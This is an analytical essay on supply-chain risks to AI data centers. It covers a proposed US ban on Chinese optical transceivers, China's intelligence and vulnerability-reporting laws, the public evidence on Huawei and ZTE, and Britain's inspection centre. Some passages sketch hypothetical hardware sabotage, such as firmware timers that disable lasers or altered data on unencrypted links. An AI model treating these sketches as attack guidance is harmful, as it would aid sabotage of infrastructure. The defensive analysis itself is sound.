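No one has said publicly whether a ban would depend on who makes a product or where it is made. Cignal AI reads the Reuters report as pointing to a ban on particular companies. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) expects a ban based on where the product is made, as in the FCC's recent listings of drones, routers, robots and power inverters. The law firm thinks a transceiver listing would probably include any module produced abroad, even if an American company designed it.

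Innolight could avoid a ban on modules made in China by shipping from Thailand. A ban on Innolight itself would also cover its Thai factories, but officials would have to decide how to treat TeraHop and Innolight modules that Cisco sells under its own name. A ban on all foreign production would affect nearly everyone. A network equipment vendor told Fierce Network, in *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, that nobody makes transceivers in the United States in any volume. The outcome would then depend on which companies got exemptions like those the government has offered with its other location-based listings.

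### What a tampered transceiver could do

*With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) reports that consultants disagree about how dangerous Chinese-made transceivers are. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, takes the danger seriously because modern modules often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, calls a transceiver a "comparatively dumb device" and thinks companies should worry more about their software suppliers and stolen logins.

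Cignal AI goes further and sees no real security risk. It argues that an optical module, unlike Huawei's network equipment, has no outside management connection. Operators manage it through the switch or server it plugs into, which is usually not Chinese. The module can't store or analyze the data passing through it, and the big cloud companies often encrypt the link anyway, using a standard called MACsec.

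Cignal AI is largely right about the theft of model weights. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes per second, so a megabyte of spare memory in the module would fill in ten microseconds. Picking out something valuable, such as an encryption key, would take processing power that a module doesn't need for its normal work. The stolen data would then have to leave the building through the operator's own network. With MACsec, the encryption keys stay in the equipment at each end, and the module handles only encrypted data.

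On an unencrypted link, a specially built module could in principle change data in transit and recalculate the ordinary checksums, which protect against accidental errors rather than forgery. MACsec would expose the change. The attacker would also need to control the chip that processes the signal. Chinese module makers generally buy that chip from the American companies Broadcom or Marvell, so the attacker would have to subvert it or add another.

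The lack of an outside management connection is less reassuring. A switch reads its modules' status and can often install new firmware on them, so an attacker who controls the switch, or the module maker's update files, doesn't need a separate connection. A malicious module could also send false temperature or signal readings. If the switch's software had a flaw in handling those readings, the module might be able to attack the switch. All this is hypothetical, as Schuman says of the whole concern, and nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese transceiver maker has done any of it.

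Cignal AI's objections don't cover sabotage. Altered firmware could turn off a module's laser after a set number of hours of use, without an outside signal, and encryption wouldn't prevent this. If thousands of modules failed at once, a training run would stop, and the operator might need replacements from the company that supplied the faulty ones. Operators can limit the damage by mixing suppliers, keeping spares and examining the firmware of sample modules, although a short test might miss a well-hidden timer.

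China would have to give up a lot to do this. Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, and most of that business would disappear once customers discovered the cause. That is a good reason to doubt Beijing would try it in peacetime, but in a war over Taiwan the sales would probably be lost anyway.

### If the supply stopped

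Two equipment vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that the government's real concern was dependence on China, because stealing data through transceivers is difficult. Beijing could halt exports without tampering with any firmware. If it did, existing clusters would keep running until they ran short of spare parts, but many new ones would be delayed.

Western companies couldn't replace the Chinese supply soon. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker whose shares jumped 18% on news of the draft ban, had $81 million of revenue from these products in the first quarter, about 3% of Innolight's. Counterpoint doubts that Coherent and Lumentum, another American supplier, could make up the Chinese companies' volume within 12 to 24 months. The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network thought that even a rushed move to US production would take two to three years, and a complete supply chain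 perhaps five to ten. Transceivers are already scarce, and McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit modules will fall 40 to 60% short of demand through 2027.

Shortages of optical components are already pushing cloud companies to find more suppliers. They used to buy from two or three and now need five to seven, according to LightCounting research described in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. Using more suppliers makes them less dependent on any one company but gives them more factories and firmware to check.

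China also depends on foreign suppliers. Innolight and Eoptolink buy American signal chips, as well as lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies had only 16% of world capacity for the scarcest kinds of laser in 2025, though it expects almost 28% by 2028. A vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers come through China, which seems to conflict with that estimate unless the vendor meant lasers packaged or assembled in Chinese factories. China has more leverage earlier in the supply chain, where it could hurt Western module makers too by restricting exports of the indium phosphide wafers on which many of these lasers are built.

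An immediate, broad ban would cause the same shortage that its supporters fear Beijing could cause. Morgan Stanley expects production of 3.2-terabit modules to ramp up only in 2028, with widespread installation in 2029, so the 3.2-terabit threshold would largely avoid this shortage and give Western companies time to build factories. But until then, operators could keep installing Chinese 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules in new clusters, so the threshold would do little to reduce the risk of tampering for several years.

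TrendForce thinks Chinese makers that move only final assembly abroad may not satisfy US regulators, and that they would also need independent firmware and testing. As with servers, the risk of tampering depends more on where engineers write the firmware than on where final assembly takes place.

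## Laws that oblige companies to assist intelligence services

Where engineers work matters partly because of the laws that apply there. According to the usual legal argument against Chinese suppliers, the state can order a company to help its intelligence services, the company can neither refuse nor tell its customers, and no independent court will stop the order. The US Federal Communications Commission relied on this argument in 2020, when it barred phone companies from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC, 2020) sets out the argument at length.

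The argument concerns what China could make a company do. It could be sound even if no Chinese company had ever tampered with anything.

### What the Chinese laws require

The central text is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the translation from China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020). The main limit is Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations.

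Anyone who obstructs intelligence work, or leaks its secrets, faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime. The law lets people complain about agents who abuse their powers, but it has no procedure for suspending a demand while a judge reviews it.

Some lesser-known articles, which apply regardless of who owns the building, may matter more to a factory. With the required documents, intelligence officers can enter restricted areas and examine files and goods. They can also take over premises and communications equipment, install their own equipment, and ask customs to exempt items from inspection.

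The counter-espionage law is narrower. During an espionage investigation, organizations must hand over relevant information and "may not refuse", according to China Justice Observer's summary of the 2014 version. A 2023 revision expanded the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, noted that the law doesn't define these terms.

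That vagueness is a problem for buyers who would rather inspect a Chinese supplier than ban it, because an auditor who collects technical details at a factory might be accused of spying. A more recent decree also restricts some kinds of supply chain investigation, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's counter sanctions framework raises more questions for multinational companies* (2026).

The third rule concerns accidental flaws. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products have had to report security vulnerabilities in them, according to Mok (2021), *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. They must report to the industry ministry's platform within two days, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. A supplier that fails to report or fix a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), according to the law firm Garrigues.

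Two days is rarely long enough to write a firmware fix, let alone install it on thousands of servers, so the Chinese government can learn of a flaw while customers are still exposed to it. An intelligence service that saw the report could use the flaw without asking the vendor for anything. The rule also has an ordinary purpose, since a government that knows about flaws can press companies to fix them. The worry is that the ministry passes reports to hackers who work for the state. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws, but it inferred this from timing.

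### Huawei's legal opinion

Huawei's main response to concerns about these laws is a 37-page legal opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which Huawei submitted to the FCC in May 2018. In *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) asked other lawyers about the opinion's claims.

Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. This is a serious argument, because the intelligence law doesn't mention backdoors and Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with law", which can be read as a general duty that takes effect only where another law gives an agency a specific power. But the intelligence law doesn't define cooperation, and Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the question of what Huawei would have to do when asked.

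The opinion also relied on the law's protection of companies' legitimate interests. Yang found no public example of a company using such protections to refuse a demand, other than by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese firm said there was no such case and no legal route for bringing one. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of published precedent is normal. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because one would expect it both if the agencies never made improper demands and if every company complied.

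Zhong Lun's third claim was that the law doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. In 2019, a Chinese vice foreign minister similarly said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. The FCC preferred an analysis by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which noted that other Chinese security laws apply only to people, companies or activities in China, while the intelligence law has no such limit. The intelligence law also doesn't define "organization", so the term could include a parent company and its foreign subsidiaries.

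The FCC cited Article 11 as proof that agencies may operate abroad, but that wording is in Article 10. Article 11 requires them to gather intelligence on foreign-backed activities that endanger China's security, which fits a narrower, more defensive reading of the law. Zhong Lun similarly argued that in counter-espionage and counterterrorism, officials can demand help only for clear and specific purposes. But in practice the authorities have treated the work of charities and of Chinese staff at foreign news organizations as national security matters.

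Huawei told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, had reviewed the Zhong Lun opinion. Clifford Chance called the opinion "a sound analysis" but added that it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from the Czech China-research project Sinopsis, reports that the review also carried a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Sinopsis pointed out that one of the Zhong Lun lawyers who wrote the opinion is a Communist Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment and prison. The Zhong Lun lawyers would therefore have had good reason to reach the same conclusion whatever they believed, though their reading may still be correct.

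Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. He submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei's position, as his critic Donald Clarke acknowledged in a post quoted in the blog article *Huawei*.

### The text and the power behind it

Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, analyzed the Zhong Lun opinion in detail and found it unconvincing. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports that he had also read the unpublished Clifford Chance review and said it generally agreed with Zhong Lun. His most important point is that what the party-state can do to a company matters more than what the statutes permit, since a government that controls licenses, loans, tax inspections and the police has little need for Article 7.

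Huawei's own legal expert conceded to the FCC that his opinion did not take account of political realities. The FCC added that China's courts couldn't be relied on to resist, since the head of the country's supreme court had told judges to reject the Western idea of judicial independence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded more broadly in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) that the Chinese Communist Party uses law to exercise power and isn't constrained by it.

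If Clarke is right, though, many of Huawei's critics also give Article 7 too much weight. Sinopsis thinks the law only codified what was already common practice, and that Western governments cite it because quoting a statute is easier than explaining the Chinese political system or publishing intelligence. If so, the danger existed before 2017 and would remain if the law were repealed. A Chinese company has no obvious way to answer this argument, because no promise it makes can bind its government.

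Clarke shows that Beijing could probably compel a vendor to assist its intelligence services, which is a good reason for caution about firmware in a frontier cluster. The argument does not include an estimate of how often Beijing would want to do so. Beijing would have to weigh the lost exports and the risk of a leak, since every engineer who carried out such an order would know about it.

### How American powers compare

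The closest American equivalent is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008 it has let the government direct American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Congress let the section lapse on June 12, 2026, but that existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

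In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help intelligence services. The definition already covered phone companies, email services and similar businesses, and now includes almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. It seems to include companies that run data centers. Critics quoted by CyberScoop warned that the change could greatly expand surveillance, and a 2026 Senate bill would repeal it, according to the text on GovInfo. The bill would also require the surveillance court's approval for the method of assistance and ban demands that aren't necessary and narrowly tailored, according to Congress Docket's summary.

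The orders of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court are classified, and a company that disobeys one can be held in contempt. US surveillance law gives foreign customers of American cloud companies little protection, because it is meant to target foreigners abroad.

The biggest real difference is that American companies can fight the government's demands in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that they can still challenge directives before the surveillance court, which must also approve the government's procedures every year. Yahoo lost such a challenge in 2008. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for data stored in Dublin, but Congress then passed a law that let the government obtain such data anyway. Still, Microsoft fought the government openly and remains one of its largest suppliers, and it is hard to imagine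 a Chinese company doing the same.

Another difference is that elected politicians argue about Section 702 in public and have now let it expire against the wishes of the intelligence agencies. It is also narrower than Article 7, because it covers the collection of communications and not intelligence work in general. It doesn't obviously authorize an order to put a backdoor in exported servers. But American agencies have other methods, and when they intercepted and altered shipments, they didn't need the manufacturer's cooperation.

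American law therefore partly reassures a buyer in Brazil or India. But an American AI developer is mainly trying to keep foreign governments out, so it has reason to distrust a Chinese supplier more than an American one even if both governments had identical laws.

### Ownership, plants and staff

China has power over a company through its owners, its premises and its employees, and for much AI hardware these are in different countries.

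Chinese intelligence officers can't use their legal powers of entry at a Chinese-owned plant abroad, such as Innolight's in Thailand, but the plant's parent company is still in China. The FCC concluded that the Chinese government could use the intelligence law to compel even Huawei's American subsidiary to assist it. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network for research on China, describes a long-term Chinese effort to extend domestic law to the foreign activities of Chinese people and companies. Local law might forbid a plant from doing what the Chinese government asks, and local staff might report the request, but they can't report a change they don't know about, such as one hidden in firmware that arrives from China.

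A Chinese order can't reach the head office of a Taiwanese or American company with a plant in mainland China, but it can reach the company's Chinese subsidiary, buildings and employees. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, warned that the law's open-ended duties could affect foreign firms through their Chinese partners and coworkers. NCSC later gave a similar warning about Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China. The rule on reporting security flaws may also apply. If engineers at a Taiwanese manufacturer's Shanghai office found a flaw in the firmware of a management controller, the company might have to tell the Chinese government within two days, even if the server was being shipped to Texas.

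The FCC thinks a company with its headquarters in China is more vulnerable than a foreign company's Chinese affiliate, because the foreign company can leave China. Its example is Google, which closed its Chinese search engine after pressure to censor results. Leaving would be far harder for Foxconn, which has a large workforce on the mainland. In 2023 Chinese officials opened tax and land-use inspections of Foxconn while its founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan. Many observers suspected a political motive, but nobody proved one. Beijing also claims Taiwan as part of China, so it could argue that Taiwanese engineers are citizens with duties under Article 7.

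Part of the FCC's case against Huawei was that even if the company's leaders resisted, Chinese intelligence would need to recruit only technicians or middle managers. The same is true at a Taiwanese or American company's plant in Shanghai.

Ownership still matters because it affects whether the rest of the company guards against tampering. A Taiwanese or American head office that learned of a tampered board would have good reason to find the culprit and warn customers. It can also keep its firmware signing keys outside China and have engineers elsewhere review changes made in China. At a Chinese company acting under orders, the people in charge of those checks could be helping to hide the change.

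The checks only work if reviewers understand the work they are reviewing. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for those systems. Checking the vendor's nationality or the location of the data centers would not have revealed the problem, because both the vendor and the data centers were American.

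## The public evidence against Huawei and ZTE

No public evidence proves that Huawei or ZTE has tampered with equipment for the Chinese state. The closest thing is an anonymous account of a malicious software update in Australia.

There is better evidence that Huawei employees sometimes had the access they would need to spy on a customer. Courts have also found that both companies broke US law and deceived people to hide it. Neither the ability to spy nor a sanctions violation proves that a company spied on its customers, though critics often conflate these points.

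### The first American exclusions

US officials began keeping Huawei and ZTE out of American networks before publishing a case against them. In 2010, for example, the phone company Sprint dropped both from the bidding for a large contract after the commerce secretary raised security concerns with its chief executive.

The House Intelligence Committee published its case in October 2012, after an 11-month investigation. In *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, committee leaders Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012) argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse telecom companies. They concluded that Huawei and ZTE "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence" and advised government agencies and private companies to buy elsewhere.

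The committee did not test the companies' products, which it said was beyond its expertise. It relied on interviews, documents and former employees, and it counted the companies' incomplete answers as evidence against them. One former Huawei employee supplied papers suggesting that the company provided special network services to what the employee believed was a Chinese military hacking unit. The papers, if genuine, show that Huawei had a worrying customer, but they contain no information about the equipment it exported.

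According to The Washington Times (2012), the committee said the equipment secretly sent data back to China. But the public version of the committee's report mentions only odd incidents at American companies that used the equipment. It doesn't name the companies or explain what happened, and it leaves the details to a classified annex. Huawei and ZTE both denied helping Beijing spy.

Colin Hawes, a law professor in Sydney, found the rest of the committee's case thin (Hawes 2022). He traced the claim that Huawei has deep military ties to a 2005 RAND report, whose only named source was a short magazine article. He also rejected the idea that the state controls Huawei through ownership, because employees hold almost 99% of the shares through a trade union fund and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds the rest. Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding had argued in 2019 that employees own only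 a claim on profits, and that the union committee holding the shares may answer to the state. Huawei's ownership probably matters less than the attention it gets suggests, because Beijing has plenty of power over private companies too.

### Australia's decision on 5G

Australia barred Huawei from its national broadband network in 2012. Huawei still went on to supply 4G equipment to the phone companies Optus and Vodafone, according to Caixin Global's *Australia Spy Chief Implies Huawei Was Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2018). In August 2018 the government shut Huawei and ZTE out of 5G without naming either. It warned phone companies against suppliers likely to receive orders from a foreign government outside any legal process.

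Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's electronic spy agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), explained the decision that October. Phone companies had kept risky suppliers at the edge of the network, where antennas connect to phones, and away from the core, which handles the most sensitive data and functions. But in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, Burgess (2018) said that this distinction breaks down in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. He was worried about more than stolen data, because power, water and hospitals would come to depend on the network.

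Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull told the journalist Peter Hartcher, for the book *Red Zone*, that he had pressed Burgess to find a way to manage the risk and would have preferred to keep every vendor. Simeon Gilding, who worked on the problem at ASD, wrote in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020) that his team drew up pages of safeguards but could not find a set that would stop a capable state from getting into the network through its own vendor. The team also concluded that, with powers like those in China's intelligence law, it could itself do a great deal without anyone knowing.

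Gilding's account is good evidence of ability because it comes from people whose job is to break into networks. He said his concern was the Chinese state's power over Huawei, not the company or the quality of its products.

The technical argument about 5G was more open to dispute. Mitchell, Huawei's public affairs director in Australia, called it a myth, and witnesses told the British parliament that core and edge would remain separate in British networks. Gilding conceded that early 5G networks were mostly new radios at the edge, but thought sensitive functions would also have to move there for 5G to deliver its promised speed. He also noted that whoever controls the radios in a 4G network can already cut off service. If so, some of the danger already existed in the Huawei equipment that Australia had allowed.

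### Two reports of actual spying

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building and a Chinese state company had built it. According to the paper's anonymous sources, technicians noticed in 2017 that the network was busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. China called the story absurd, and the African Union's leadership denied it too.

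Le Monde did not accuse Huawei of stealing the African Union's data. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, later pointed out that Huawei had supplied much of the building's computing and network equipment. Huawei denied any part in a leak. If Le Monde's report is right, somebody in China spied on the African Union, but the spies could have been the builders, technicians or outside hackers. In 2020 Reuters reported that a Chinese hacking group had stolen footage from the building's security cameras, which suggests spies had other ways in.

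The second report is the only detailed public account of tampering with Huawei's equipment on a customer's network. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians had installed a malicious update at a large Australian phone company in 2012. The update copied communications and sent them to China for a few days, then deleted itself. Bloomberg's sources were mostly former officials who had been briefed on the case, and some said it had been central to several governments' distrust of Huawei.

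Hawes found several weaknesses in Bloomberg's story. Investigators arrived too late and recovered only fragments of the code, so they reconstructed the attack from informants and intercepted conversations. Telstra, Australia's biggest phone company, had never installed Huawei equipment in its networks, and Optus and TPG denied that anyone had compromised theirs. Bloomberg could not say what the attackers took. Huawei's security chief replied that nobody had ever produced tangible evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. One of the story's reporters had also co-written the disputed 2018 article about Supermicro boards.

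The denials aren't conclusive, since a phone company has little to gain from admitting such a breach. Intercepted conversations can also be better evidence than Hawes allows. But even Bloomberg found no sign that Huawei's leaders knew about the update, so by its account, spies had infiltrated the company.

### Wiretap systems and forgotten logins

Three other allegations concern access to customers' networks. The best documented involves KPN, the largest Dutch phone company. In 2021 the newspaper de Volkskrant obtained a 2010 report that KPN had commissioned from the consultancy Capgemini. The consultants found that Huawei staff, including some in China, could listen to calls on KPN's mobile network without authorization. They could also see which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping, which would have let a Chinese spy find out whether they were being monitored.

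KPN said that it had never found Huawei taking customer data, and Huawei denied misusing its access. The Capgemini report is strong evidence that Huawei could have done so, because KPN's consultants wrote it for internal use, well before the public dispute over 5G. It also shows that KPN had given Huawei far more access than the supplier needed.

US officials made a more serious accusation in February 2020. They told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had kept secret access to its equipment's lawful-interception interfaces, which police use to tap phones with the network operator's help. A manufacturer isn't supposed to be able to use these interfaces without the operator's knowledge. The officials said Huawei had been able to do this since at least 2009. Huawei denied the accusation and said that only operators control the interfaces.

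Deliberately building in hidden access would count as tampering even if nobody ever used it. But the officials published no code, model number or test that outside engineers could check, and they did not say publicly that Huawei had used the access. Wiretap interfaces are a danger no matter who makes them. In 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers used the wiretapping functions of Ericsson equipment to eavesdrop on the Greek prime minister and about 100 others. Chinese hackers later reached wiretap systems at large American phone companies, which had mostly kept Huawei out of their networks.

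Vodafone's experience in Italy mainly shows poor engineering. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found "backdoors" in Huawei home routers and other network equipment in 2011 and 2012. One of them was Telnet, an old and insecure way of logging in to a device remotely. Vodafone said that Huawei had left in a diagnostic tool, that nobody could have reached it from the internet, and that Vodafone had found no unauthorized access. Huawei said the problems were mistakes and that it had corrected them.

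Still, Vodafone's internal documents show that Huawei agreed to remove Telnet from the routers, that Vodafone's testers later found it had not been removed, and that Huawei then said it needed the function. This is more troubling than the flaw itself, because a customer can live with a bug more easily than with a supplier that says it has fixed one when it hasn't. British inspectors, who have examined far more of Huawei's code than anyone else outside China, also found serious defects but did not attribute them to the Chinese state.

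Almost all the specific spying accusations are against Huawei. ZTE's worst publicly known flaw of this kind was a fixed password in one of its smartphones, which let apps take full control of the device. ZTE confirmed the flaw in 2012 and issued a fix.

### The court cases

On November 24, 2026, after a trial that began in September, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 10 of 12 counts. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026), the crimes included violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing American companies' trade secrets. Jurors acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal. The judge will sentence the company in September 2027, and the penalties could reach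 billions of dollars, as Sisak and Neumeister (2026) reported in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*.

Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco, and that a worker had taken an arm from a T-Mobile testing robot so that colleagues could measure it. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, blamed a few of the company's more than 200,000 employees and said it had recalled the routers and disciplined those responsible. The racketeering acquittal partly supports his account, since jurors did not accept that the whole business was a criminal enterprise.

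In *Huawei versus the US*, Saunders (2026) asked in November why the prosecution had rested its case without producing any evidence of espionage. Part of the reason is that none of the charges was espionage, so prosecutors didn't need any. Lee (2026) reported in *Turning Point* that the judge had told prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party were not on trial, and that the government had asked to close the courtroom for three witnesses. The trial therefore offers little evidence for or against spying.

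The closest the trial came to evidence of Huawei spying on its customers was testimony about Iran. *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York* (Neumeister, 2026) described the first witness, Parham Baheshti, who had worked for an Iranian internet company. He recalled a meeting where Huawei staff pitched a way to analyze what Iranians did online. This suggests that Huawei was willing to help a government watch its own people, which is ugly but different from secretly spying on the customer. It wasn't unique to Huawei. Nokia Siemens Networks, a European competitor, acknowledged in 2009 that it had sold Iran a system for monitoring calls.

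Huawei's other American cases also concern stolen technology. Bishop (2026), in *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*, counted two criminal cases still open in April. The second, in Seattle, accuses two Huawei units of conspiring to steal T-Mobile's trade secrets, according to The Express Tribune's *Huawei loses trade secrets case against US chip designer*. In 2019 a Texas civil jury found that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets from CNEX, a chip startup that Huawei had sued. But the jury awarded no damages and also found that CNEX's co-founder had broken his contract with Huawei, according to Orrick, a law firm.

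ZTE's case was simpler because the company pleaded guilty, in 2017, to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. Its employees had hidden and deleted records to keep the trade from investigators. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the people involved, some of whom had received full bonuses. The department cut ZTE off from American parts, and the company stopped most of its operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, saying that China was losing too many jobs, and the department restored ZTE's access. In return, ZTE paid another $1 billion, set aside more money to cover penalties for future violations, replaced its management and accepted outside monitors.

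These cases matter to buyers because many security checks, including the one NIST demonstrated, rely on the vendor's own records. Buyers have reason to doubt the records of a company that deceived banks and federal investigators for years.

But governments single out these two companies because they answer to the Chinese government, not because they have been dishonest. Ericsson, a Swedish company and one of the main alternatives to Huawei, agreed in 2019 to pay more than $1 billion to settle American bribery charges, then pleaded guilty in 2023 after breaking the terms of the settlement. It still sells equipment to American phone companies.

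### What secret evidence could add

Officials often suggest that they have seen classified evidence they cannot publish. Such evidence could answer the questions that the public record leaves open. An intercepted order from a Chinese intelligence officer would show that the state had asked a vendor for help. A complete copy of the Australian update could show whether it carried Huawei's genuine digital signature, and so whether the attackers had help from inside the company.

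There are hints that such evidence exists. In January 2020 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on a confidential foreign ministry note, according to which American intelligence proved that Huawei had worked with China's security agencies. Huawei denied it. That month Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. British ministers may have found the intelligence weak, or they may have believed it and thought they could manage the risk.

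Other evidence casts some doubt on the accusations against Huawei. Hawes cites a 2019 Los Angeles Times investigation in which US intelligence officials admitted privately that they had no hard evidence for the worst claims about the company. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which officials had known of the Australian update since 2012. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency broke into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links to the Chinese military, but nobody has published what the agency found.

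Readers can't judge evidence like this because they can't see who supplied it, what analysts disagreed about, or what the agency left out. Intelligence agencies have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing an intercepted call reveals which line is tapped. But they also have their own interests, and the same leaked documents show that the NSA wanted to spy on other countries through Huawei's equipment, which would be harder if those countries stopped buying it. American agencies' record doesn't settle whether to believe them either, since they were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and right about Russia's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022.

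### Whether a ban needs proof

Gilding's case for excluding Huawei doesn't depend on any past offense. An intelligence service with access to a foreign network would want to save it for something important, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. He argued that by the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment. Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote in *Australia and the great Huawei debate* (2019) that, given the risks and Huawei's lack of transparency, it would have been negligent to let such vendors into 5G. A government can reject a supplier without the proof a criminal trial requires, since no company has a right to the contract.

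A company can't defend itself against this argument, because no inspection can clear it if finding nothing doesn't count in its favor. A government could also use the same reasoning to protect a domestic manufacturer. Foster (2012), in *The U.S. House Intelligence Committee Scapegoats Huawei*, noted that the committee's report also discussed the finances that let Huawei and ZTE undercut Western competitors, which is a trade complaint. OXIL similarly criticized the "alarmist rhetoric" of the American campaign, which overlapped with trade negotiations. Trump's rescue of ZTE is the best evidence for this suspicion of protectionism, because it made a penalty for breaking the law look like a bargaining chip.

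Hawes also disputes that Beijing can simply order companies to spy. He notes that Chinese companies regularly resist Party policies that would cost them money, and that the security services are divided and corrupt. These points usefully undercut the idea that every Chinese company obeys every order. But ignoring an environmental campaign is much safer than refusing an intelligence officer, and Hawes doesn't give an example of a company that refused one.

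The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hawes accepts that keeping Huawei out of 5G may be prudent. His main objection is that a ban creates a false sense of security while hackers keep breaking into other companies' equipment. Gilding does not claim to know of any misconduct by Huawei.

Gilding is right that a buyer shouldn't have to wait for proof, particularly when the possible loss is permanent. A phone company can replace its radios, at great expense, but an AI developer can't take back stolen model weights. His argument needs limits, though, or it would justify banning anything. It is strongest where the vendor keeps access after delivery. Huawei's technicians maintained networks for years and installed updates on them, and Gilding warned that even a careful review of the code is useless if the next update can replace it. In a frontier cluster, the closest equivalents are the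 companies that write firmware for management controllers and switches. The argument is much weaker against a company that supplies a bare circuit board and has no access to it after delivery.

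## What Britain learned by inspecting Huawei's products

Gilding doubted that reviewing a vendor's code could make its equipment safe. Britain ran the longest public test of such reviews when it let Huawei into its phone networks and spent a decade inspecting the products it sold there. The inspectors found hundreds of flaws, but for most of that time they could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

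### A Huawei laboratory with British vetting

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the center. Its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and a few recruits had to leave because they failed the vetting. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the center's yearly list of products to examine.

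From 2014 an oversight board supervised the center. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, phone companies, Huawei and the center itself. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say, according to the terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

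Huawei paid the people who inspected its products, which was an obvious conflict of interest, so the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. The auditors found only small problems. In the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), for example, they noted three reports on low-impact flaws that had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the phone companies. The center's harsh findings about its owner are probably better evidence of its independence than the audits.

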